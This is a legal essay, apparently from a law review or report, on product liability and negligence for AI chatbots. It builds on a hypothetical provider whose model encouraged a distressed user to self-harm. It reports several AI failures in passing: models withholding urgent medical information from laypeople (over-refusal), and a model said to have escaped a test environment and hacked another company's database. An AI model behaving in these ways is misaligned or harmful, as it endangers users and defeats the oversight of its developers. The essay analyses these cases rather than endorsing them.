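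For complex products, *Potter* added a test in which the jury learns about the design's risks and usefulness, then decides whether a reasonable consumer would consider it unreasonably dangerous. In *Bifolck*, a suit over a smoker's death from lung cancer, the Connecticut Supreme Court renamed this the risk-utility test. Plaintiffs must now state whether they claim that a safer alternative existed, that the design's risks clearly outweighed its usefulness, or both. The court also worried that section 2(b) would shield novel products that have no alternative. That concern applies less to language models, because a provider can usually add a safeguard to an existing model.

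The rules differ as follows. Under all of them, the plaintiff must also prove that the defect caused the injury.

| Rule | What the plaintiff must prove about the design | What the provider must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations, in California and Connecticut | It fell below ordinary users' minimum safety expectations | Nothing, and a showing of benefits is no defense |
| Risk-utility, in California | Nothing beyond causation | Its benefits outweigh its risks |
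| Risk-utility, in Connecticut | Its risks make it unreasonably dangerous, with or without an alternative | Nothing |
| Section 2(b) of the Third Restatement | A reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe | Nothing |

According to the Connecticut Supreme Court, only Alaska, Hawaii and Illinois had followed California in shifting the burden by 1997. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, writes that most courts now use some form of risk-utility test for design, but that the strict requirement of an alternative design "has not been widely adopted".

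### What does an ordinary user expect of a chatbot?

The consumer-expectations test would suit Neil because he could win without experts on machine learning. *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026), a California Court of Appeal decision, shows the risk of relying on that test alone. Mallory Harcourt left the key fob in her four-day-old Tesla with the doors open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car into gear and drove it into her, fracturing her leg and pelvis. She dropped every other theory and argued only that consumers do not expect a toddler to be able to drive a car. The trial judge ended the case before the jury could decide it, and the appeals court agreed.

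The California Court of Appeal accepted that consumers may well have that expectation. But nearly every injury from a product is unexpected, so surprise alone cannot prove a defect. The court found that the state's supreme court had recognized shared minimum expectations in two situations: when a familiar setting lacks a familiar safety device, such as a handrail within reach of a bus seat, and when a product fails in an extreme way, such as a car exploding. Lower courts had also applied the consumer expectations test to air bags and asbestos, but not to a drug's rare side effect. A product's complexity does not rule the test out. In *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co* (2002), a California appeals court thought that drivers might have minimum expectations of an air bag in a frontal crash, even if they could not explain how one works.

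Neil's best argument is that the model's failure was extreme. People who tell a chat model that they want to hurt themselves do not expect it to encourage them, and jurors can understand that without an engineer's help. Alder would reply that users have no settled expectations of a model deep into a long conversation, just as car owners have none about toddlers starting cars with key fobs. This reply seems weak, since writing to a chat model about distress is much more ordinary than letting a toddler start a car. Neil would have more trouble using the model's earlier crisis messages to show what users expect, because they are evidence only of his own experience.

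The consumer-expectations test is harder to apply to a wrong answer about a drug dose. Users may expect a model to be right most of the time, but they can't judge from everyday experience what error rate is acceptable. Their expectations could also rise with advertising or fall as they get used to mistakes. In *Barker*, the California Supreme Court refused to let consumers' low opinion of a product reduce its maker's responsibility, so a plaintiff whose expectations were low can still use the risk-utility test.

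Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases have reason to plead both tests, as Zane Shamblin's parents did when they sued OpenAI in November 2025. Shamblin, who was 23, died by suicide after what his parents describe as a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT. In their complaint, as summarized in McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they allege that the product failed ordinary expectations of safety and that its risks outweighed its benefits when safer designs were feasible. The safer designs they propose include refusing or ending conversations about self-harm, sending users in crisis to real help, and using safeguards already in place elsewhere.

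### What could count as a safer design

An alternative design helps the plaintiff only if the provider could have used it at the time of release, it would probably have prevented the injury, and its drawbacks would have been acceptable. Defense lawyers regard feasible alternative design as one of the main limits on suits over chatbots, according to Law360's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026). In California, Neil would formally have to prove only causation, but he would still need to answer Alder's evidence on feasibility and drawbacks.

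Causation is difficult because the model's replies vary. The California Supreme Court held in *Soule* that General Motors was entitled to a specific instruction on this point. If Soule would have suffered the same injuries in a car with a proper design, the defect did not cause them. Suppose Neil's experts replay his conversation many times. Alder's model gives a harmful reply in a fraction *r*<sub>0</sub> of the runs, and a version with the proposed safeguard does so in a smaller fraction *r*<sub>1</sub>. If the replays resemble the real conversation and the safeguard never makes a safe reply harmful, the chance that it would have prevented the reply Neil received is

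1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>/*r*<sub>0</sub>.

A fall from 12% to 3% gives a 75% chance that the safeguard would have prevented the harm, which is more likely than not, but a fall from 12% to 8% gives only a 33% chance. Neil can therefore lose his case even if the safeguard was well worth adding for users as a whole.

**Different training.** Neil could propose that Alder reward the model for directing distressed users to help, instead of for agreeing with them. To support this, he would need a retrained version of the model, or test results from a version that Alder had considered and rejected. He would probably need access to the weights or internal records to get either. He would also have to show that the new training did not make the model much worse at other tasks, because a change to the weights can affect replies on any subject.

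An **output filter** is a separate program that reads each reply before the user does and can block dangerous ones. This is easier to test because Neil's experts can run the harmful message through the filter and see whether it gets blocked. They must also test the filter on ordinary conversations, where it may block a novelist's scene or a question from a worried friend. If Alder already used such a filter in another service, that would be strong evidence that using one here was feasible.

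**Ending the conversation.** Neil would have to identify the event that should have triggered a cutoff, such as a statement of intent or a set number of hours, and show that it came before the harmful reply. Alder could answer that a cutoff might leave a person in danger with nobody to talk to, much as the loader's manufacturer argued about seat belts. Neil's proposal would be stronger if the cutoff also connected the user to a trained person. McGuireWoods reports that the Shamblin complaint alleges ChatGPT announced such a handoff when none took place.

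Age checks cannot help Neil, who is 26. The family of a 14-year-old would have to show that the check would have identified their child as a minor, and that the provider would then have blocked the account or applied stricter settings. They would need evidence on how many children get past the check. The provider could point to the burden on adults, who might have to hand over identity documents even to ask everyday questions.

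**Limits on memory.** Some services keep details from earlier conversations and use them in later replies. A plaintiff could argue that this deepened the user's dependence, and test this by rerunning the conversations with and without the stored details. But memory can also reveal that a user has been getting worse for weeks. A plaintiff who argues that the provider should not have kept details from past conversations would have trouble also arguing that it should have noticed the user's decline across them.

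To catch false accusations, law professor Eugene Volokh suggests in The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that a model could automatically recheck accusations before showing them to the user. When he asked ChatGPT for law professors convicted of crimes, it named one who it said had faced plagiarism allegations. When he asked for more detail, it withdrew the claim and apologized. If a model often invents quotations, the provider could also stop it from using quotation marks outside fiction.

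Volokh borrows the idea of an alternative design from product law to analyze negligent damage to reputation. The same method could apply to a false medical claim that leads to physical injury. The plaintiff would have to show how often the second check corrects a false statement, how often it withdraws a true one, and how much cost and delay it adds. One successful follow-up question is weak evidence, because the model might also have apologized for a correct answer. Volokh accepts that such designs may be infeasible or may reduce the model's usefulness too much.

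### Weighing the costs of a safeguard

Suppose Alder's model contributes to $400 million of harm a year. A safeguard that interrupts risky conversations would prevent 60% of it, or $240 million. It costs $30 million a year to run and wrongly interrupts 2 million harmless conversations. If each wrongful interruption costs users $20, the safeguard's total cost is

$30 million + (2 million × $20) = $70 million.

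Leaving it out then fails the risk-utility test, because Alder would save $70 million but cause $240 million in harm. If each interruption costs $150, the saving rises to $330 million, and leaving it out passes. The result changes at $105 per interruption.

Alder's accounts would show the $30 million. The number of wrongful interruptions is harder to establish, but reviewers could estimate it from a sample of conversations, although they could not always tell whether a user was in danger. The remaining figures are much less certain:

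- **The $400 million of harm.** Many injuries never come to light, and some would have happened without the model. Someone also has to put a price on deaths and suffering.
- **The 60% reduction.** A test can show how many dangerous replies the safeguard stops, but not how many injuries would have followed from them.
- **The cost of an interruption.** Nobody buys or sells interruptions. Most are a small annoyance, but one that cuts off a question about an overdose could be fatal.

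If nobody can choose between $20 and $150, the burden of proof decides the case. Alder loses in California, where it must prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks, but wins under section 2(b), which requires Neil to prove that the alternative was reasonable.

Hindsight can also change the result. Suppose Alder had good reason before release to expect only $50 million of harm a year. The safeguard would have seemed likely to prevent $30 million of harm at a cost of $70 million, even at $20 per interruption. Alder could defend leaving it out where the plaintiff must prove that the risk was foreseeable. A California jury would instead use the $400 million of harm discovered later.

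A provider that puts this calculation in writing also takes a risk. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, a 1981 California case, Ford had to pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, over a Pinto whose fuel tank ruptured. According to Gringras's *Defensive AI*, Ford had calculated that a fix at about $11 a car would cost more than paying burn victims, and left the tank as it was. A jury may well react badly to a similar memo about a chat model, even though the legal test calls for much the same comparison.

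### When a safer model for one person is worse for another

Neil's jury will hear much more about Neil than about the people whose conversations a safeguard would interrupt. General Motors raised a similar concern in *Soule*, where it objected to the consumer-expectations test partly because, it argued, jurors would focus on one accident and forget everyone else who used the car. The California Supreme Court responded by limiting the test and requiring juries to weigh risks and benefits in complicated cases.

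Courts have dealt with this problem in physical products. In *Self v. General Motors*, a case that *Barker* discusses, a passenger was injured when the fuel tank exploded in a crash. Moving the tank might have prevented that explosion but caused more injuries in common types of accident. The jury therefore had to consider more than whether moving the tank would have protected the passenger.

A rule that ends any conversation about suicide might have helped Neil. It could also shut out a counselor preparing for work, a bereaved parent, or someone who finds it easier to tell a model about suicidal thoughts before telling a doctor. Alder might apply the rule only to people who seem to be at risk, but it would then have to identify them correctly. Neil's claim can survive this objection, but the experts must test his proposed safeguard on other users' conversations as well as his own.

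Over-refusal could also be a defect. Gringras, a researcher at Harvard's public health school, describes a woman who asks a model about persistent headaches, failing side vision and weight loss. The model's answer is that headaches are common and that screens can strain the eyes. When a physician describes the same symptoms, the model names a possible pituitary tumor and recommends an urgent scan. Gringras reports finding this pattern in IatroBench, his comparison of how six leading models answered laypeople and physicians.

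He argues that a patient harmed by such an omission would have unusually good evidence of an alternative design, because the provider already gives the fuller answer to physicians. This is strong evidence that the alternative is feasible, but weaker evidence that it would be safer for everyone, since a frightened patient may not be able to put an unlikely diagnosis in perspective as a physician can. Gringras replies that the model could explain how uncertain it is and still name the danger. The patient would also have to prove that the fuller answer would have led her to see a doctor in time, and a court might ask what a prudent person would have done with it.

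If courts accept this argument, a provider cannot avoid liability simply by making its model refuse more. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh fears that liability will push companies toward more refusals anyway. He argues that juries are poor at telling strong expert evidence from weak, and that companies will respond by restricting even accurate information about real people. He adds that new companies may be unable to afford litigation or insurance, but notes that courts have generally allowed design claims in other industries despite the same concerns.

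### Can a design be defective if nobody can find the flaw?

A provider may object that no engineer wrote the harmful reply and no line of code corresponds to it. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) address a broader form of this problem. They argue that tort law assumes either a tool under someone's control or a person who can bear responsibility, and that an autonomous AI system is neither. They think the system's independence hides the human choices behind its behavior, so they propose that courts trace responsibility back to those choices by examining how the system operates, including its safeguards.

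A plaintiff can base a design claim on how the model behaves, without finding the flaw in its weights. The shipyard workers in *Potter* proved that the tools vibrated too much, and their engineers showed ways to reduce the vibration. Neil could similarly show how often the model encourages users in crisis and how a filter or a change in training affects that rate. He would still need reliable tests to show this.

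Product law also allows evidence about the developers' conduct. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) notes that a plaintiff can cite developers' choices about training settings, data cleaning and testing. She argues that courts should focus on whether the developer or the user was better placed to prevent the harm at low cost, instead of tracing each output to one of them. For Neil's injury, that was almost certainly Alder. But the design may still not have been defective, because Alder may have had no safeguard worth its cost.

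### Is a rare bad reply a manufacturing defect?

Neil could avoid the weighing of risks and benefits if the harmful reply were a manufacturing defect. The California Supreme Court noted in *Barker* that comparing a product with others of the same line can reveal such a defect, and gave the example of the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes. A harmful reply that appears once in ten thousand conversations looks similar, and Alder did not intend it.

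The comparison works only if each reply is a separate product. It is more natural to treat the model as Alder's product, and every copy of the model has the same weights and the same chance of producing the reply. Replacing a cracked bottle with another from the same factory would probably remove the danger, but replacing one copy of the model with another would not. Alder's choices about training, temperature and safeguards also affect how often the reply appears. A rare bad reply is therefore better seen as a result of the design. Treating every unintended reply as a manufacturing defect would come close to making Alder an insurer against all harm from its model, which the court said strict liability does not do.

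A plaintiff has a somewhat better argument if the provider has published rules for how its model should behave, since a jury might treat those rules as specifications. Even then, every copy of the model would break them equally often.

### Sharkey's comparison with drugs and medical devices

Sharkey would address the uncertainty about a new model's risks by borrowing from drug regulation. Before a drug reaches the market, its manufacturer must run three phases of clinical trials and submit the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Even then, Sharkey notes, little is known about how the drug will affect the larger and more varied population that will take it. Manufacturers therefore have to watch for new dangers and update their labels. Lawsuits give them another reason to look for problems and can reveal information that regulators then use.

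She argues that AI needs a similar combination of review before release and liability afterwards. A provider cannot anticipate everything that millions of people will type, so under this approach it would have to keep looking for problems after its initial tests. The FDA had already authorized roughly 700 AI-enabled medical devices by late 2023. It initially approved only devices with "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use, but has since begun to adapt its rules to algorithms that do.

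The comparison also answers the argument that a model is unlike any other product because users help shape its output. Sharkey cites *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court considered equipment that became dangerous after someone added asbestos parts. The majority held that the equipment's manufacturer could have a duty to warn, partly because it was often better placed to do so than the maker of the parts. A user's messages are similarly added later, and Alder knew that some users would write to its model in distress.

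The main weakness of the comparison is that Alder would lack the evidence a drug company can bring to court. Clinical trials measure a drug's benefits and harms for a particular use in a defined group of patients. No such trial establishes the overall benefit of a model that people use for tax questions, poetry and conversations about suicide. Another difference is that a design claim is easier to bring against a model than against a drug, because Alder can add a filter or a cutoff to the model it already sells, while changing a drug's molecule makes it a different drug.

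Sharkey sees product liability partly as a transitional measure that can produce information until regulators know enough to write good rules. The amount of information depends on how far the lawsuits go. When a case settles before trial, as *Garcia* did, no jury considers whether the provider should have included the safeguard it left out.

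## When is it careless to release a model?

In a design-defect trial the jury judges the model, while in a negligence trial it judges what Alder's managers, engineers and safety staff did, from the first tests to the night Neil was hurt. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Neil can bring a negligence claim whether or not a language model is a product.

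### The conduct a jury can examine

Before release, Alder could have checked how often its model encourages self-harm in long conversations, and delayed the release if the rate was too high. Its responsibility continued after release, because in a closed release it could still read complaints, review flagged conversations and change the model. In Ramakrishnan's example, a user shows signs of being suicidal while talking to one of a company's chat models. A week later she asks a different model from the same company about tall buildings nearby, and it answers. That answer looks harmless by itself, but the company may have been careless if it could have connected the two conversations and did not.

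A provider can also limit who gets a model at first. In 2019 OpenAI released the smallest version of a language model and held back the larger ones because it worried about misuse. In 2026 Anthropic gave a powerful new model to selected organizations, including some that run critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. Such organizations can use early access to fix weaknesses in their own systems. If Alder had released a similar model to everyone on the first day, a jury could ask why it didn't limit access first.

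The duty of care also covers models meant only for internal use. Leaving a model's weights poorly protected may be negligent, because a thief who copies them can remove the safeguards. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database. Product liability would probably not apply to such harm, because it covers only products that someone has sold or otherwise distributed.

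### Careful companies with defective models, and the reverse

Suppose Alder spent months testing its model with psychologists, and the tendency that harmed Neil appears only after weeks of daily use, which no reasonable test would have covered. In that case Alder was not negligent, but a California jury could still find the design defective under *Barker*.

Suppose the model is as safe as anyone could make it. Alder's software flagged Neil's conversation hours before the harmful reply, but the company had cut its review team and nobody read the alert. Ramakrishnan argues that if people have to do the monitoring, their failure does not make the model defective. The same is true when a provider gives a dangerous unreleased model to a firm that plainly lacks the competence to use it safely. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's Supreme Court recognized a duty to guard stored anthrax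 against theft and criminal use. The danger there came from how someone stored the anthrax, not from a defect in it.

Neil has to identify exactly which act was careless. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find that the Chevrolet Blazer's design had no defect and also find that General Motors had designed it negligently. If Neil loses on design defect, he probably can't win by arguing that the same design choice was careless. A claim about unread alerts would survive, because it concerns Alder's staffing rather than the model's design.

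Releasing a model can itself be a breach of the developer's duty of care. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court described a drug company's duty as a continuum that runs from giving warnings to keeping a drug off the market. A company breaches that duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Few general-purpose models will be that harmful. The reasoning is more useful for challenging a narrower decision, such as posting the weights for anyone to download, opening the app to children, or releasing the model in March instead of April.

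### Four more weeks of testing

Suppose Alder is ready to release its model, and its safety team asks for four more weeks. The delay would cost $50 million. The team has a 20% chance of finding and fixing a fault that would otherwise cause $400 million of harm. Under the Hand formula, the expected saving is

20% × $400 million = $80 million.

This is more than the $50 million burden, so reasonable care requires the delay. If the chance is only 10%, the expected saving is $40 million and Alder may release on schedule. The expected saving equals the burden when the chance is 12.5%.

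Nobody at Alder can know the chance that precisely, but recent test results can help them estimate it. If the team found three serious faults last week, stopping the tests now is hard to defend. The burden is also debatable, because it should include what users lose by waiting. If the delay would deprive them of help worth $40 million, the burden rises to $90 million and the delay is no longer required, even if the chance is 20%. Alder's fear of losing customers to Birch should count for less, since those customers would still get a model.

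Alder might instead open the model to a small group for those four weeks. If this costs $15 million and has a 15% chance of revealing the fault in time, it reduces expected harm by $60 million, less any harm to the first users. A full delay would reduce expected harm by another $20 million but cost another $35 million, so Alder could reasonably choose the limited release.

Proving that Alder should have waited does not prove that waiting would have protected Neil. A 20% chance of finding and fixing a fault can arise in different ways:

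- The fault was certain to be there, and the tests would have caught it one time in five. Neil can show only a 20% chance that the delay would have prevented his injury, so under the ordinary rule he loses.
- There was a 25% chance of a fault, and the tests would have caught it four times in five. Before release, Alder's calculation is the same, since 25% × 80% is also 20%. But once the injury has revealed that the fault existed, the chance that testing would have caught it is 80%, and Neil wins.

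Models are so opaque that a plaintiff may be unable to show what an omitted test would have found. Ramakrishnan reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability, sees this as a reason not to rely on negligence. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often require less proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), the Second Circuit let a factfinder infer causation where an act was negligent because it raised the risk of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. The court awarded full damages, although the sailor may well have been beyond rescue.

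Without a relaxation like this, a provider could skip every test that had a less than even chance of catching a fault and never be held liable for skipping it. But *Zuchowicz* was unusually favorable to the plaintiff, and Neil could not count on a judge to follow it.

### Why negligence suits a general-purpose model

Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, defends negligence as the main basis for suits against AI developers, though most scholarship on the question prefers something stricter. He argues that a broad duty of reasonable care suits general-purpose models because it covers harms that nobody wrote a specific rule for. These models do so many things that their makers, unlike the maker of a program that diagnoses one disease, cannot foresee most of the ways they might fail or be misused.

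He also argues that strict liability would make providers too cautious. Suppose a provider is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If it must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse too often, because it pays for all the harm but receives little of the benefit. If it pays only when answering was unjustified, its interest is closer to the public's. He thinks liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market in this way.

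Weil and the economist Steven Shavell reply that governments can subsidize activities that benefit others and still make the people or companies behind them pay for the harm they cause. Ramakrishnan points out that a general grant would leave the provider with the same reason to block the question about doses. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would change that, and it is hard to imagine an agency running one.

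Ramakrishnan's argument about catastrophes is weaker. He imagines a provider with $5 billion in assets choosing among three safety programs, which cost $10 million, $50 million and $200 million. If the provider caused $200 billion of harm, it could lose only its $5 billion. The table adds each program's cost to the provider's expected loss, assuming that under negligence a provider pays nothing if it meets the court's standard.

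| Program | Chance of catastrophe | Strict liability | Negligence, if $50 million is enough | Negligence, if only $200 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the provider picks the cheapest program. Negligence leads to a better result if the court accepts the middle program. The $200 million program is by far the best for society, since it cuts the expected harm from $2 billion to $200 million. But if a court insisted on it, a purely self-interested provider would choose the cheapest program again. Real juries do not draw such a sharp line, and Ramakrishnan accepts that the incentive depends on how closely verdicts follow reductions in risk.

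He does not think any liability rule is enough. A company that investigates its model's dangers creates evidence for future plaintiffs, which gives it a reason not to look. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature. By 2026 he was calling for independent experts or officials with legal power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

### How product law can mislead a jury

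Ramakrishnan thinks the language of the risk-utility test will sometimes direct jurors to the wrong question. Developers find a model's weights by trial and error during training, so the real complaint may be that the provider tested too little and missed a dangerous behavior. In that case, jurors asked about "an alternative design" are indirectly being asked how much testing was enough.

The difficulty grows when several safeguards work together. How many human reviewers Alder needs depends on how well its software flags conversations, and vice versa. A jury deciding negligence can consider both at once, while a jury deciding whether the design was defective would have to separate the software from the staff. If a second model does the monitoring, the court may also have to decide whether that model is part of the product Alder sold or an internal tool, a question that has nothing to do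 with how careful Alder was.

Ramakrishnan also worries that product law, which grew up to protect consumers, still tends to take their point of view. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), bombing victims sued the maker of fertilizer used in the bomb. The Tenth Circuit rejected their design claim partly because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Courts could apply the same reasoning to victims of a cyberattack if the model was as helpful as the attacker expected.

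These are predictions about how jurors and judges will think, and Ramakrishnan offers no experiment to support them. Sharkey notes that product law also leaves room for evidence about developers' choices. Neil can bring both claims together in most states, but the jury would then hear one body of evidence and might use the language of design when deciding whether the developer took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan is open to treating models as products, as long as product law supplements negligence rather than replacing it.

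### When the harm is only emotional or financial

Neil's injury is physical, so the limits on duty for purely emotional or financial harm don't apply to him. Ramakrishnan describes two cases where they might. In one, a model talks to a child in a highly sexualized way and causes severe distress. In the other, a sales agent built on a model defrauds a customer. Even if the provider was careless, existing doctrine would probably give neither victim a claim.

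The rule on financial loss goes back to decisions such as *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which a lender lost money by relying on an audit report that accountants had carelessly prepared. The lender could not recover the money from the accountants because the two had no special relationship. Ramakrishnan compares the fraudulent sales agent to a stock trader's parrot that escapes and chatters about the markets. The trader owes nothing to anyone who buys shares on the parrot's advice, and the doctrine gives courts no way to distinguish the two situations.

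A general duty to avoid causing distress or financial loss would go too far. Some users grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and few people would want courts to award damages for that. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a narrower duty, under which developers must take reasonable care not to release a model that does things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them, such as fraud. A developer that took such care would owe no damages, even if the model did one of those things anyway.

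He gives several grounds for the new duty. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behavior. Courts have created new torts, such as invasion of privacy, when the old ones lagged behind ordinary moral views. Developers also make the agent that does the harm, which ties them to it more closely than an employer is to an employee. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue a bank for poorly supervising an employee it should have known might commit fraud, although the loss was purely financial.

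The argument based on promises is the weakest, as Ramakrishnan partly concedes, because a victim will rarely have relied on a company's commitment to a government. The New York case is better support, but it depended on one employee's past behavior. A plaintiff would need comparable warning signs about the model, perhaps from the developer's own tests.

### When the malfunction is itself the evidence

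Neil might struggle to prove what Alder did wrong, because Alder has the records and few outsiders can interpret them. Many of the independent experts used to work for AI companies, and testing groups depend on those companies for access to models. Ramakrishnan proposes that a clear malfunction should be enough to get a plaintiff's case to a jury.

The proposal builds on *res ipsa loquitur*, the rule that let the waitress in *Escola* win without pointing to a specific careless act. The older version of the rule requires that the defendant had exclusive control, which fits a chat model badly because the user's messages help shape every reply. Under the Third Restatement, the test is instead whether this type of accident ordinarily happens because someone in the defendant's position was negligent. In product liability law, the malfunction doctrine similarly allows courts to infer a defect.

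Ramakrishnan would let a jury draw a similar inference about a developer's care. He suggests two definitions of a malfunction: behavior that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it, or behavior that violates a clear expectation of safety. Encouraging a user to commit suicide would meet either definition, but a plausible diagnosis that turned out to be wrong probably would not. After a malfunction, the jury could find for Neil without expert testimony about Alder's conduct, but it would not have to, and Alder could respond with evidence of its testing. In a stronger version of the rule, Alder would have to prove that it had been careful. Neil would still have to prove causation under either version.

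Whether a jury can soundly infer carelessness from a harmful reply depends on numbers that nobody has published. Suppose a careful provider's model encourages self-harm in one of every million conversations with distressed users, and a careless provider's model does so in twenty of every million. If careless providers handle a tenth of these conversations, they account for 69% of the harmful replies, so a jury that blames carelessness will usually be right. If they handle only a fiftieth, their share falls to 29%, and the jury will usually be wrong. Ramakrishnan reasons that a malfunction this bad suggests the developer either missed a serious risk or knew of it and released the model anyway. But a developer may also have known of a very small risk and reasonably accepted it, and this possibility matters more as the number of conversations grows.

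This objection is stronger against shifting the burden of proof than against letting the jury hear the case, because the provider holds the figures and can show them. Another concern is that plaintiffs would stop seeking documents that the public ought to see. Ramakrishnan doubts this, since proof of serious misconduct can bring punitive damages, and plaintiffs already allege such misconduct, including that OpenAI cut short GPT-4o's testing.

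### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Some activities are so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for the resulting harm, however careful they were. Blasting with explosives is the usual example. In a 2024 article, Renee Henson would extend this rule to catastrophic harm from AI, including general-purpose models. Weil has argued for something similar in several papers.

In Ramakrishnan's account, Weil argues that courts in negligence suits look for a precaution the defendant failed to take, and rarely ask whether the defendant should have engaged in the dangerous activity at all. A truck driver who takes a long scenic route puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call the choice of route negligent. If a model causes harm through behavior that current science cannot predict or prevent, a court may find no precaution that the developer failed to take.

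Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large, poorly understood risk can itself be careless, as selling the drug was in *Lance*. AI developers defend themselves by saying that they took reasonable precautions, and he has found no case in which one argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to foresee or prevent.

That reply works for reckless releases but is weaker for people hurt by a reasonable one. Suppose Alder's model is certain to have the fault, and Alder does its four weeks of testing. The fault still has an 80% chance of getting through, which leaves $320 million of expected harm. Victims bear that loss under negligence unless they can show that the release was unreasonable, whereas Alder bears it under strict liability. Alder would still pay $50 million for the tests, because they would reduce its expected liability by $80 million, but it would also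 have to ask whether the release was worth the remaining $320 million. This is the best argument for strict liability, and it is strongest where the provider keeps most of the profit and strangers bear most of the risk.

The existing doctrine is poorly suited to it, however. Courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and have refused to extend it to gun makers. The Third Restatement also excludes any activity in common use, which rules out an ordinary chat app and may soon rule out much more. Ramakrishnan adds that nobody can clearly define an "abnormally dangerous" ability. A model that attacks a power grid unaided qualifies, but it is unclear whether one that finds weaknesses in complicated code does. A legislature could list such abilities, though it would have to keep revising the list.

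### Other ways to assign responsibility

Bryan Choi and Chinmayi Sharma, both law professors, would keep negligence but hold AI developers to a professional standard, as courts do with doctors. In most malpractice suits, other doctors testify about what competent practice required, and that largely settles what the defendant should have done. A similar rule would give jurors more guidance than the phrase "reasonable care" does, and would keep their attention on how developers built and tested the model. But AI development has little of medicine's licensing, shared training or long-settled methods, and a standard based on the habits of a few companies could protect those companies.

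Under vicarious liability, a company pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, and some scholars would treat models similarly. This would compensate the customer whom the sales agent defrauded without requiring any new duty of care. Ramakrishnan acknowledges this advantage but finds that the analogy soon fails. Once a stranger has downloaded a model, it is no longer like an employee of its developer. And if a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible, the developer's liability could depend on whether the model made up the answer or took it from a bad database the developer supplied. In the second case, the model may have behaved reasonably even though the developer did not.

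A court would also need a standard for deciding when a model is "negligent." It could compare the model's error rate with that of human doctors, but this works only while most doctors do not rely on the same model.

In an article due in 2027, Kenneth Abraham and Sharkey propose that the type of harm determine whether courts apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or no liability. Courts would then not have to apply the same rule to a defamatory answer and a house fire. But a single general-purpose model can cause nearly every type of harm, so its provider would face several standards at once, and lawyers would argue over which one applied.

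### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute, which wrote the Restatements, is now working on the question. Its Council approved the project, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2024. Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ramakrishnan lead it. The participants include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, along with Sharkey, Choi, Sharma, Abraham, and the judges who made the conflicting rulings on social media, Kuhl and Gonzalez Rogers.

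Geistfeld has said that there are too few decided cases for a restatement, so the Institute is writing "principles" instead. According to *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), the law firm Ballard Spahr's summary of an interview with him, the aim is to work out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". The interview covered testing, monitoring and guardrails as parts of reasonable care. Preliminary drafts existed by May 2026, but only members and participants can read them.

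The two leaders' own articles suggest what the arguments will be about, though they do not commit the Institute. Geistfeld has criticized the usual case for strict liability because it overlooks how much more insurance would cost. He has also argued that the Third Restatement in effect discarded section 402A's consumer-expectations test by tying malfunctions to departures from the maker's intent. That argument could allow courts to use product law in some of the cases that Ramakrishnan would handle through negligence.

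The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, according to the American Law Institute's announcement. It could help a court decide whether Alder was careless toward Neil, but not whether a provider owes anything to the defrauded customer or the distressed child.

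## Does it matter that a competitor's model was safer or less safe?

In the hypothetical case, Birch's model stopped the conversation in seventeen of twenty runs, and Neil's lawyers will argue that Alder could have built a model that did the same. Alder may answer that most companies' models would have continued the conversation, or that it works harder on safety than any rival. Either side may also point to Alder's own earlier and later models.

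Courts allow comparisons with other models as evidence in some form, but rarely treat any of them as decisive. A competitor's safeguard helps to prove that a safer design was feasible. Common practice is evidence of what reasonable care requires, and being safer than the rest of the industry is evidence that a provider was careful. The provider's other models can show what it already knew how to do.

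### What a rival's safeguard proves

A plaintiff can most easily prove that a safer design is feasible by pointing to one that another company already sells. Under comment d to section 2 of the Third Restatement, part of the commentary published with the rule, competing designs in actual use are relevant evidence. This evidence can also help a defendant whose product was the safest in use when it was sold, because the plaintiff may struggle to prove that a better design was practicable. But an expert can still persuade a jury that one was, even if no manufacturer had adopted it.

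Comment d also criticizes the phrase "state of the art", because lawyers use it for industry custom, for the safest technology on the market and for the leading edge of scientific knowledge. For a chat model, these could differ widely. Most providers might display a crisis line number, one might connect the user to a trained person, and a university laboratory might be able to detect a user's decline over several weeks. Neil could rely on the laboratory's method if Alder could practicably have used it at release.

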